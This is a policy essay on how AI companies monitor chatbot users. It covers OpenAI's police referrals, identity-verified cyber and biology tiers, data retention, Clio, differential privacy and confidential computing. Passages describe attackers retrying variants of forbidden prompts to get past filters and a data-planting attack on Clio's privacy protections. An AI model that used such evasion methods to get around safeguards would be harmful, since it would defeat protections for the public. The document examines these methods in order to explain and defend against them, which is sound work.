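Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, so if the company reported every flag, the police would investigate about 111 harmless people for each dangerous one. Flagging a tenth as many harmless people would help, but 92% of the flags would still be wrong.

Human review changes the result considerably. Suppose reviewers refer 90% of the dangerous people who are flagged, and 1% of the harmless ones, for deeper investigation. Suppose that investigation then keeps 90% of the dangerous people referred to it and 10% of the harmless ones.

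| Stage | Dangerous people remaining | Harmless people remaining | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Automatic flag | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Human review | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Deeper investigation | 729 | 100 | 88% |

After the last stage, most reports to the police concern someone dangerous. But each stage also misses some dangerous people, and 271 of the original 1,000 are never reported.

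The 1% error rate for reviewers is probably too low. Reviewers see harmless people only after a program has mistaken them for dangerous, so many of those people will have written something alarming. Reviewers also can't tell whether a man who describes a gun has one.

The improvement comes from reading private conversations. In this example, staff read messages from 100,000 harmless people, and reviewers who consider context will see more than the sentence that triggered the flag. Some of those people were writing fiction, and others may have been describing abuse or an intrusive thought they would never act on. Most will presumably never learn that anyone read their messages.

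The numbers also depend on how often the system makes a new judgement. If it wrongly flags 100,000 different people every week, it exposes 5.2 million people's conversations in a year. At 15 minutes per flag, the work would require about 630 full-time reviewers. To save money, a company could raise the score needed for a flag, which would protect more people's privacy but miss more threats. It could also let a model do the first review, which would mean fewer humans read the conversations but would not necessarily reduce the number of conversations analysed closely.

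Nobody outside OpenAI can replace these assumptions with real figures. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but it gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no baseline (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). With a billion weekly users, 200 referrals is about one for every five million people. That rate could reflect careful review or a detector that misses most threats.

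The figure does show how much policing now starts with a report from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 for the previous six months. OpenAI therefore volunteered more reports in three months than it received content requests in six, although one request can cover several accounts.

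OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The most useful numbers would be how many flags staff reviewed and how many referrals the police judged to be well founded, because a count of referrals alone would show neither the loss of privacy nor the benefit.

### The case for reporting more people

Tumbler Ridge is the best evidence that OpenAI's old threshold was too high. Trained staff reviewed the account and were worried enough to discuss calling the police, and the company now says it would call them. People who are planning violence have no reason to give a chatbot the target, weapon and date in one conversation. A rule that requires all three will tend to catch people who are unusually open about their plans.

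A report might also have allowed police to learn things OpenAI couldn't see in the messages, by speaking to relatives or finding out whether there were guns in the house. But the attack came more than seven months after the ban, and no one can know whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented it.

OpenAI's reports can lead to an arrest. In spring 2026 a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to Huxiu, he described waiting for her in her gym's car park and shooting her if she refused to take him back. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his chats. Police found that he had also been harassing and threatening the woman directly. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation, IT之家 reported in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了*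 (2026), citing USA Today.

This case supports monitoring, but it provides little evidence about whether the threshold should be lower. The man had named a victim, a place, a method and a deadline, so he would probably have met OpenAI's old criteria too. Successful referrals are also more likely to become public than mistaken ones, because an arrest leaves court records and a police visit that ends without one usually doesn't.

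### The case against

As a company lowers its threshold further, it flags more harmless people for each additional dangerous person it finds. In the example above, 1,810 people remain after human review. Suppose the company tells reviewers to pass on anyone who worries them, and they then pass on 97% of the dangerous people and 5% of the harmless ones. That adds 63 dangerous people and 4,000 harmless ones. If the company reported all of them to the police, more than 60 additional innocent people would come under suspicion for each additional dangerous person.

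A wrong report can do serious harm. At a minimum, it discloses a private conversation to the police, as a false parental alert discloses one to a parent. A visit from armed officers is also dangerous for someone in crisis. In February 2026, a man in Hartford, Connecticut, called the police to say he was having a mental health crisis and was going to hurt himself. Officers were trying to calm him when another officer arrived and, within 30 seconds, shot the man as he approached with a knife. He died a few days later. His case didn't begin with a chatbot, but a company that reports more people in distress will cause more encounters of this kind.

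Chats can also mislead police about the facts. The Florida man told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns, as 박 reported in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026). The file that reached the sheriff's office contained his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. His texts to his former girlfriend corroborated the threat. When a chat is the only evidence of intent, the missing replies could matter a great deal, because they might show that the chatbot had suggested a story or encouraged a fantasy.

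The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) gives an example of a lower threshold. Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 about threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats made in conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and the company handed over users' identifying information even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible. An employer has good reason to be cautious about its employees' safety, but here the company reading the messages was also the target, and it had little to lose by reporting too much.

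Some people may stop confiding in chatbots. Huxiu compares the problem with the debate over *Tarasoff*, a Californian case from the 1970s that established that therapists may have to protect people their patients threaten. Critics worried that patients would then hide violent thoughts and miss the treatment that might have stopped them. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not measure what chatbot users do. Many people could be affected. If 0.15% of a billion users show signs of suicidal planning in a week, as OpenAI's 2025 figure suggests, that is 1.5 million people. If 1% of them stopped writing about it, 15,000 people a week would lose whatever help the chatbot gives them, including referrals to a crisis line.

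OpenAI's change of criteria seems justified on this evidence, because it lets reviewers act on a credible threat even when a detail is missing. The evidence for reporting every alarming conversation is much weaker. Figures on what police found after each referral could change that judgement in either direction.

Some protections don't require the company to identify anyone. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and the weapons used in them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Historians and journalists lose some useful answers, but OpenAI doesn't have to judge users' intent. OpenAI is also working on stricter limits for users it predicts are under 18, even if their chats show no sign of violence. Errors in age prediction will lead to errors in who gets these limits. Other planned measures, such as intervening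 when a user fixates on violence, still require software to analyse the conversation, but no human has to read it.

### What Canada's bill would change

*Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which the Canadian government introduced on 10 June, would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when a chatbot company should notify the RCMP about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Unlike OpenAI's threshold, this wording doesn't require the danger to be imminent. But the commission could recommend reports in only some of these cases, and it would have to take privacy and freedom of expression into account. The bill calls for guidelines, not a binding duty to report.

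The binding duty requires a chatbot to act when a user says they intend to kill themselves or seriously hurt another person. It must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a human. Software can do this during the conversation without storing the message or learning the user's name, so it intrudes much less on privacy than a police report does. False alarms are also less harmful, since a novelist who sees an unwanted crisis number can ignore it.

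The bill states that it does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. In practice, a chatbot cannot interrupt a user who expresses violent intent unless something analyses every message for signs of that intent. The bill also exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not conversations with chatbots. A person who confides a violent thought to a friend by private message would therefore have more legal protection than one who confides it to ChatGPT.

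Companies would have to give the commission their referral criteria, the number of referrals, the agencies they notified and the circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances. This is more than OpenAI publishes now, but the bill does not expressly require companies to report how many conversations staff read or how many referrals proved groundless.

Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before a parliamentary committee, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). On 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year. British Columbia's attorney general said in June that the law could not come soon enough, although it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety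 bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The government's review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect.

### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

Conversations a company keeps can be read by people who have nothing to do with safety. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train ChatGPT, and wanted chat logs that might show the chatbot reproducing their work. A court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June 2025, according to Law360.

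The order overrode users' choices to delete their chats. Someone who had written about a violent thought and then deleted the chat could reasonably have expected it to disappear from OpenAI's servers, but the company had to keep it for the lawsuit. OpenAI's duty to keep saving such logs ended on 26 September 2025, TechRound reports. The two sides had agreed to end it, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the agreement on 9 October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). Logs already saved remained available to the publishers, and OpenAI had to keep preserving data from accounts the publishers singled out, according to Particle.news' *Judge Ends Broad ChatGPT Log Retention, Keeps Targeted Exceptions in NYT Case*.

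In a separate dispute, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations, a small sample of the "tens of billions" it stored. OpenAI had to remove identifying information first, and strict confidentiality rules applied, including lawyer-only access in some cases, according to Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

Removing names and email addresses does not always make a conversation anonymous. A user might write that she teaches chemistry at the only school in a town and is being treated for alcoholism. Anyone who knows the town could work out who she is. In its objection of 10 December, OpenAI (2025) cited legal research on the failures of anonymisation. If just one conversation in 10,000 still identified its author, the sample would expose 2,000 people to whoever could read it.

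OpenAI had offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang refused, and on 5 January 2026 Stein upheld the orders to produce all 20 million, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he also rejected the argument that handing over the logs would invade users' privacy. A narrower search would have exposed fewer people, but it would also have let OpenAI decide which evidence its opponents saw.

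People can also use stored conversations to hold a company to account. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits can quote what ChatGPT told the shooter only because someone kept the messages. A company could delete ordinary chats within days and keep flagged ones longer, which would leave less to hand over in a copyright case while preserving the evidence in a case about violence. But it would keep some of its users' most sensitive conversations the longest, and at the error rates assumed above, more than 99% of the people flagged would never have been dangerous.

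## Identity checks for cyber and biological capabilities

A penetration tester breaks into a company's computers with its permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. If the tester asks a chatbot to turn a known flaw in a web server into a working attack, the request can match a criminal's word for word. Classifiers that scan conversations are of limited help, because a criminal can also claim to have permission. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore reserve some cyber and biological uses of their models for people who prove their identity and organisations that show what work they do.

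Most users never face these checks. Anyone can ask a standard model to review code or fix a known bug. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public model Fable 5.1 will also look for flaws in software, but if a user asks it to exploit them, the company's filters send the request to its less capable Opus models. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser filters, and only vetted users can use it.

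### OpenAI's cyber tiers

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025, when it required a government ID for access to its advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* currently limits each person to verifying one account or organisation. This stops someone from using one passport for many accounts, but OpenAI or its vendor presumably has to keep some record of the passport to detect reuse. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the check identified organisations, not the individual users within them.

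OpenAI started a separate programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated ID checks. It later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak. Its Blue tier covers defensive work such as malware analysis, and its Red tier adds penetration testing and exploit development.

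Suppose a freelance researcher who hunts for software bugs applies for Blue. The researcher must be at least 18, pay for a ChatGPT plan and register a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in. The researcher must then pass a government ID check and a "know your customer" identity check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI then reviews the request and may refuse it. If OpenAI approves, several models will refuse fewer of the researcher's requests, but the newest ones, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, will behave as they do for everyone else. Only Red changes how those two models respond, and individuals cannot apply for it.

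An organisation describes its security work on a form. Persona, the vendor that also handles ChatGPT's age appeals, may then ask it to prove that it is a real business. Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the strongest model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval, and by default software can reach it only from approved network addresses.

### Anthropic's cyber tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers.

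| Tier | Who can apply | What they must supply | What they may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | ID or business details, and a description of their security work | Analyse malware, respond to attacks, confirm that a flaw is real |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report, and an assurance that they run background checks | Test systems with permission, develop exploits |
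| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also proof that they may test critical systems, and a list of what Red Team Access prevents them from doing | Test power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |

Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for the top tier. In all three tiers it still prohibits some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

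Individuals verify their identity with a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic can view them when needed, such as for an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, but its help page does not specify the period.

An application can also reveal information about people who did not apply, which an age check does not need. An in-house testing team has to name its leader, and a small testing firm may submit a client reference or a redacted report on a client's weaknesses.

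### Biology programmes for institutions

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in April 2026. The first customers included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now describes two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while Research gives access to stronger models after a further review. Applicants must verify their organisation and explain their research. Academic labs at US universities have a separate route.

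A second programme gives organisations broader biological help from OpenAI's general models. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an institution promises to have controls against misuse by its staff and to name someone who oversees access. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over use that breaks the terms. OpenAI thus passes part of the monitoring to the employer, which knows the researcher and can inspect the laboratory.

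Anthropic has a newer programme, developed with the US government, that gives life scientists access to its Mythos models. Its Fable models block professional biology and drug development queries. The programme had enrolled its first participants by the time Mythos 5.1 came out, and only US organisations could use that model then.

None of OpenAI's biology programmes accepts individuals without an institution. A scientist between jobs can still use the standard models, but cannot qualify for these programmes by submitting more documents.

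### Thirty days of stored conversations

Some businesses have an agreement called *zero data retention*, under which an AI company does not store their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms may need this to keep promises to their own clients. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering it by default for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' storage for all these models, including the public Fable models. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

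Anthropic's reason for the policy is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker can send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. If each has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 300 will work about 95% of the time. A filter that keeps no record of earlier messages cannot detect this pattern. Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

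According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI instead promised to keep the option and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Either the customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across the conversations, and OpenAI learns the type and severity of any problem but not what anyone wrote.

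Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* has since announced a similar system, in which customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's software analyses it. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention, so some large organisations lost that option for only a few months. Neither system is for people with ordinary consumer accounts.

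In Anthropic's version, the software sends its warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This works well if the customer is a bank and a thief is using an employee's login, but badly if the customer is the attacker, although Anthropic's filters and enforcement systems still apply. In OpenAI's version, OpenAI can suspend such a customer, but its staff cannot check whether the warning was right unless the customer shares the conversation.

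### Whether verified users get more privacy

Verified users of Anthropic's cyber programme usually get less privacy than other business customers. They must accept data retention even on Opus and Sonnet models, which other eligible businesses can use with zero retention. By default, Anthropic's staff may also review what its systems flag. Organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos keep that exemption in the programme.

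OpenAI says that granting Daybreak access does not change a customer's retention settings. But a project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention generally has to set up Private Safety Processing. In biology, OpenAI monitors the Research tier, which requires a deeper review, somewhat less strictly than the Discovery tier.

Anthropic's approach makes sense if the main danger is a thief or a dishonest employee who uses a genuine account. It also creates a risk, because a penetration tester's conversations may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A hacker who copied a month of them from a testing firm could learn how to break into its clients. Storing the data with the customer avoids putting many firms' secrets in one place.

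### What the checks might catch

Identity checks for cyber and biological capabilities are easier to justify than most. Few people need to write exploits or design pathogens' proteins, so a company can closely examine those who do without burdening everyone else. A single misuse could harm thousands of people. Someone who has handed over a passport also has reason to fear being traced, because stored conversations could help investigators connect a suspicious exploit to a named customer.

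There is much less evidence that the checks work. OpenAI and Anthropic do not state on their programme pages how many applications they have received, approved or refused, or how many verified users they have caught misusing a model. One of the few public figures comes from Becker's Hospital Review, which reported that in May 2026 about 50 organisations were in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early programme for Mythos.

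Suppose 100,000 people want help with exploits and 1,000 of them are attackers. An identity check that passes 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the attackers would stop 950 attackers but refuse 9,900 honest people, about ten for each attacker stopped. If half of the stopped attackers get equally good help elsewhere, the ratio doubles to about 21 honest people refused for each attacker who goes without that help. A company could estimate the first ratio by auditing a sample of its refusals.

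Banks have much longer experience with such checks. Under "know your customer" rules, they must identify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, put the worldwide cost of complying with financial crime rules at $206 billion a year in 2023, though that covers far more than identity checks. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze probably about 0.2% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That percentage does not capture other crimes the rules may deter or useful records they may give investigators. The rules also exclude some people. The World Bank counted about 1.4 billion adults without an account in 2021, and missing documents were a common reason.

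AI companies can expect lower costs than banks, since they check only a small share of their users, but they are unlikely to catch more. A bank sees the money move, whereas an AI company may see an exploit being written but not what the user does with it. Banks in most countries also follow similar identification rules, so a launderer can't easily find one that doesn't ask for ID. But someone OpenAI refuses can download an *open-weight model*, which anyone can run on their own computer without showing ID or leaving a log. The checks therefore protect the public only while the restricted models are clearly better than open-weight ones, though that period may still give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

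### Who is shut out

The rules favour people with established employers. An independent researcher, however skilled, can reach only the lowest cyber tier at either company. Anthropic requires a small firm to have been registered for at least a year or to have other proof, such as recent public credit for finding a flaw, so a new testing firm may not qualify.

Nationality also matters. Daybreak is not available in every region. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said the company considers whether an applicant's legal environment could let someone compel access, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable concerns about where a capability might end up, but an honest researcher cannot change their country's laws.

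Other people fail identity checks for trivial reasons. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer described being locked out after submitting a Taiwanese ID in Chinese for an account with an English name. This is a single report, but OpenAI's rules make such mistakes hard to correct, because support staff cannot override a verification result or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not promise to approve them again.

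In June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company turned both models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026). The government had lifted the restrictions by 30 June (Sobhan, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies now need to consider whether to evaluate users' nationality. A lasting order of this kind could extend identity checks from security professionals to every user. A company could also start using the passports it already has on file to check nationality.

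More precise filters shut out fewer legitimate users without requiring anyone to identify themselves. Anthropic estimated that its changes for Fable 5.1 would make its cyber filters interrupt users of Claude Code, its programming tool, about 60% less per session. Part of the reduction came from letting everyone search for software flaws. When a company can safely open a task to the public, defenders no longer have to show ID to do it.

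### Stolen and borrowed identities

An ID check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. Anthropic has seen misuse attempts involving credentials stolen from business customers. Both companies have responded by making accounts harder to steal. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to use a hardware key, and it turns off password sign-in and ordinary email recovery. A user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

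A hardware key does not stop an account's owner from lending it to someone else. A user in the forum thread *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible* argued that anyone can have someone else verify an organisation for them, so the checks mostly inconvenience honest developers. The user wanted OpenAI to look for bad behaviour instead, but that would mean analysing more of everyone's activity, including that of the many users who never ask for anything dangerous.

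### Why proof of a profession is not enough

Proving once that a user is over 18 settles an age rule for good. A penetration test needs the agreement of each target's owner, so proof that a user is a penetration tester doesn't show that today's test is authorized. A certification body could issue anonymous credentials like those in the European age app, which would let testers prove their qualification without giving a name, but a qualified tester could still attack a former employer.

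For some requests, the company could check whether the user has permission to test the target instead of checking who the user is. A website's owner can prove control of it by placing a code on the site, and a model could then help test only that site. The company would learn which site the user controls but would not need to see their passport. This would not work for someone looking for flaws in a downloaded copy of a web browser, because the same flaws exist on millions of other people's computers. Biology has no obvious equivalent, since a dangerous protein design could harm people wherever someone makes it.

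Anonymity also conflicts with one of the main reasons for these checks, which is to trace misuse to a person. Unlinkability protects adults who prove their age and barely weakens the age rule. If a tester's requests were equally untraceable, investigators could not connect an exploit used in a crime to the person who requested it, and a dishonest tester would have less to fear. An independent body could hold the link between name and account and release it only under a court order, so that the AI company would not know the tester's identity but investigators could still obtain it. That body would then hold a list of people able to build cyberweapons, which foreign intelligence services would have good reason to steal.

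## Clio and other ways to monitor use without reading each conversation

An identity check shows who opened an account but not what they do with it, so AI companies also look for misuse in conversations. In December 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system in which a model reads a large sample of conversations and staff see only descriptions of the groups they fall into. Clio has exposed abuse that no single conversation would have revealed. But staff can't tell from a group's description which accounts to ban, so Anthropic also runs a version whose results can be traced to individual users.

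### How Clio works

Suppose a tenant in Leeds asks Claude for help with a letter to her landlord about mould, and her conversation is in the sample. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe what happens next:

1. A small, cheap model answers set questions about the conversation and leaves out private details. For the topic, it might write "drafting a complaint about housing conditions".
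2. Another model turns that sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups conversations whose numbers are close together.
3. The software drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
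5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group that could identify a person or a small organisation.

An analyst then sees a title such as "Help tenants write complaints" and the size of the group. At 2024 prices, the process cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a similar test with harmful topics, such as drug manufacturing, it was right 84% of the time. Real conversations are messier than generated ones, so the researchers also checked 200 real ones by hand and found that 96% of the summaries were accurate.

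To test privacy, a model scored how easily text from 5,000 real conversations could identify someone. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information. The share fell to 1.5% after the first summary, and the model found no private information in the final descriptions.

An outside test was less reassuring. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a copy of Clio and added invented medical conversations to a set of public ones. They simulated an attacker who knows a target's age, gender and one symptom and can plant conversations in the data. When Claude models ran the copy, the attacker named the right illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% by guessing from the same facts. With another company's models, the attacker could extract the illness almost without error in up to 65% of cases. Clio's final check flagged none of the 163 descriptions that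 revealed an illness, often because it rated age, gender and symptoms as too general to identify anyone.

Those results come from sets of about 1,000 conversations. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the attacker could confidently extract the illness of only 2% of targets, even when starting with five symptoms. Kairouz also works at Google and helped design a rival system, Urania, though that doesn't affect the measurements.

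Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and commissioned a privacy audit from Imperial College London. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the auditors spent two weeks on data due for publication and could not identify any user. Anthropic considers it impractical for an attacker to plant conversations, because the attacker would not know when a study was sampling and most of the planted text would never be sampled. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn of a study in advance.

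Anthropic is probably right that the attack would rarely work against a chosen person. If a study sampled 250,000 conversations from 100 million, the target's conversation would have a 1-in-400 chance of being included. But the attack shows that a model's judgement is weak evidence that a description is safe.

### From a group to an account

In September 2024 Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff looked into the accounts, found that they belonged to an automated network producing spam, and banned them.

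To do that, Anthropic had to give up some of Clio's protections. In safety investigations, Anthropic does not drop small groups or remove identifying descriptions, and the results "can be linked back to individual accounts", according to its *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* Only a few authorised staff may see these results. They can trace a suspicious group to the accounts in it and read the conversations if Anthropic's systems have flagged a violation. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) says the company does not automatically ban anyone based on Clio's results.

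That promise covers only part of Anthropic's enforcement. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, so staff cannot have read the conversations behind most of the bans. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000 of them. The published totals do not show how many bans began with Clio.

Clio is also poorly suited to finding one dangerous person. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot identify rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. A spam network leaves thousands of similar conversations, while someone planning a shooting may leave only a handful. A company that wants to refer such a person to the police still needs a system that judges individual conversations.

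But Clio can help make that system less intrusive. Anthropic compared Clio's groups of conversations with the output of its safety classifiers and found that the classifiers often wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their characters' combat statistics. Fixing such errors means fewer harmless users come under suspicion.

### Differential privacy and the parameter epsilon

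*Differential privacy* replaces a model's judgement about what is safe to publish with a mathematical limit. Imagine running the same analysis on two sets of conversations, D and D′, which are identical except that one of them contains one extra conversation. The analysis is differentially private if, for every possible set of results S,

Pr[result from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result from D′ is in S] + δ

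and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 0.04, no result can become more than about 4% likelier because of one conversation. If ε is 1, it can become 2.7 times likelier. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain conversation is in the data. Leaving δ aside, the published results could raise that suspicion to 10.4% at most in the first case and 23% in the second.

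Analysts usually do this by adding random noise to their counts. With ε at 0.04, a simple count would typically be off by about 25. That error hardly matters for a group of 10,000 conversations, but it is larger than an entire group of 20.

In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a simplified version of Clio. Their system adds noise when it groups conversations and again when it counts keywords in each group. The model that writes the final descriptions receives only the selected keywords, so it cannot repeat other details from the conversations. The table shows how many of the topics found without privacy protection the system still found with it. The total ε is the sum of the values for each step.

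| Total ε | Most that one conversation can multiply a result's probability | Topics kept |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| 5 | 148 | 8% |

With the noise turned off, Urania kept 91% of the topics. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. Even the strictest setting gives a weak formal guarantee, but the guarantee is an upper limit on what an attacker could learn, and a real attacker may learn less. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked both systems in a test with Claude models, 48% of the illnesses they extracted from Urania at an ε of 25 were correct, compared with 100% of those from Clio.

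Google has since used Urania at a much stricter privacy setting. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini, and kept the total ε at or below 0.04. They still obtained roughly 800 groups. Random sampling probably helped, because an outsider cannot tell whether any given conversation was in the sample. Google did this to study how people use the product, not to enforce rules.

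The guarantee covers one conversation, but many people have hundreds. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, an ε of 0.04 becomes 4, and the limit on the change in probability rises from 4% to a factor of 55. Differential privacy also protects only what Google publishes, and Google still holds the original conversations.

A regulator could check the proof and inspect the code, but it could not tell from a published table whether the company had added the noise. It also could not use the results to find an offender, because removing any one conversation would barely change them.

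### Classifiers on the user's device

A *classifier on the device* checks text or images on a person's own phone or computer. The provider can design it to report nothing, or to report only that it found a problem. Apple's Communication Safety feature, for example, blurs nude images on a child's phone without notifying Apple. Some of the age checks described earlier also estimate age from a face without sending the image to a server.

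Running a classifier on the user's device protects privacy less with chatbots, because the largest models run on the provider's servers and the conversation has to go there anyway. A classifier on the phone could show a crisis line to someone who writes about suicide, but the provider would still receive the message. Privacy improves much more when the chatbot itself runs on the device. The provider may then see none of the conversations, but it also cannot investigate patterns across many users.

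A regulator could install the app, feed it test messages and monitor what it sends. But anyone trying to evade the classifier can test it the same way, and someone who controls the device may be able to turn it off.

### Confidential computing

*Confidential computing* uses hardware meant to keep even a server's operator from reading conversations while the server processes them. The processor encrypts its memory, computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and signs that fingerprint with a key built into the chip. A user's phone can compare the signed fingerprint with the fingerprint of published code and refuse to send anything if they differ.

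Suppose a regulator has approved a program that reads conversations and releases only monthly totals. The signed fingerprint would show that the company ran that program and not one that also copies names. The company would see the totals but none of the text, as long as it kept no other copy. The program could also release conversations that score above a fixed danger threshold, which would allow enforcement against accounts. The regulator could verify the threshold, but the company's staff would still receive every harmless conversation that scored above it.

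The fingerprint identifies the code that ran but doesn't show whether that code is any good. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware, sometimes using physical access that a data centre's owner would have.

Apple has used a similar design since 2024 for AI requests that are too large for a phone. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has combined protected hardware with differential privacy. In that system, a model summarises text inside the hardware, and differential privacy limits what the combined results reveal. Both examples show that the technology works at scale, but neither system enforces rules against chatbot users.

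### Auditing a system instead of its users

Aggregate data is more useful for checking a company than for catching a user. In spring 2026 Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use their own questions to analyze about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* explains that the researchers received only categories and percentages. A regulator could use the same arrangement to measure how often a chatbot engages in romantic role play on accounts marked as belonging to minors, without learning who the minors are.

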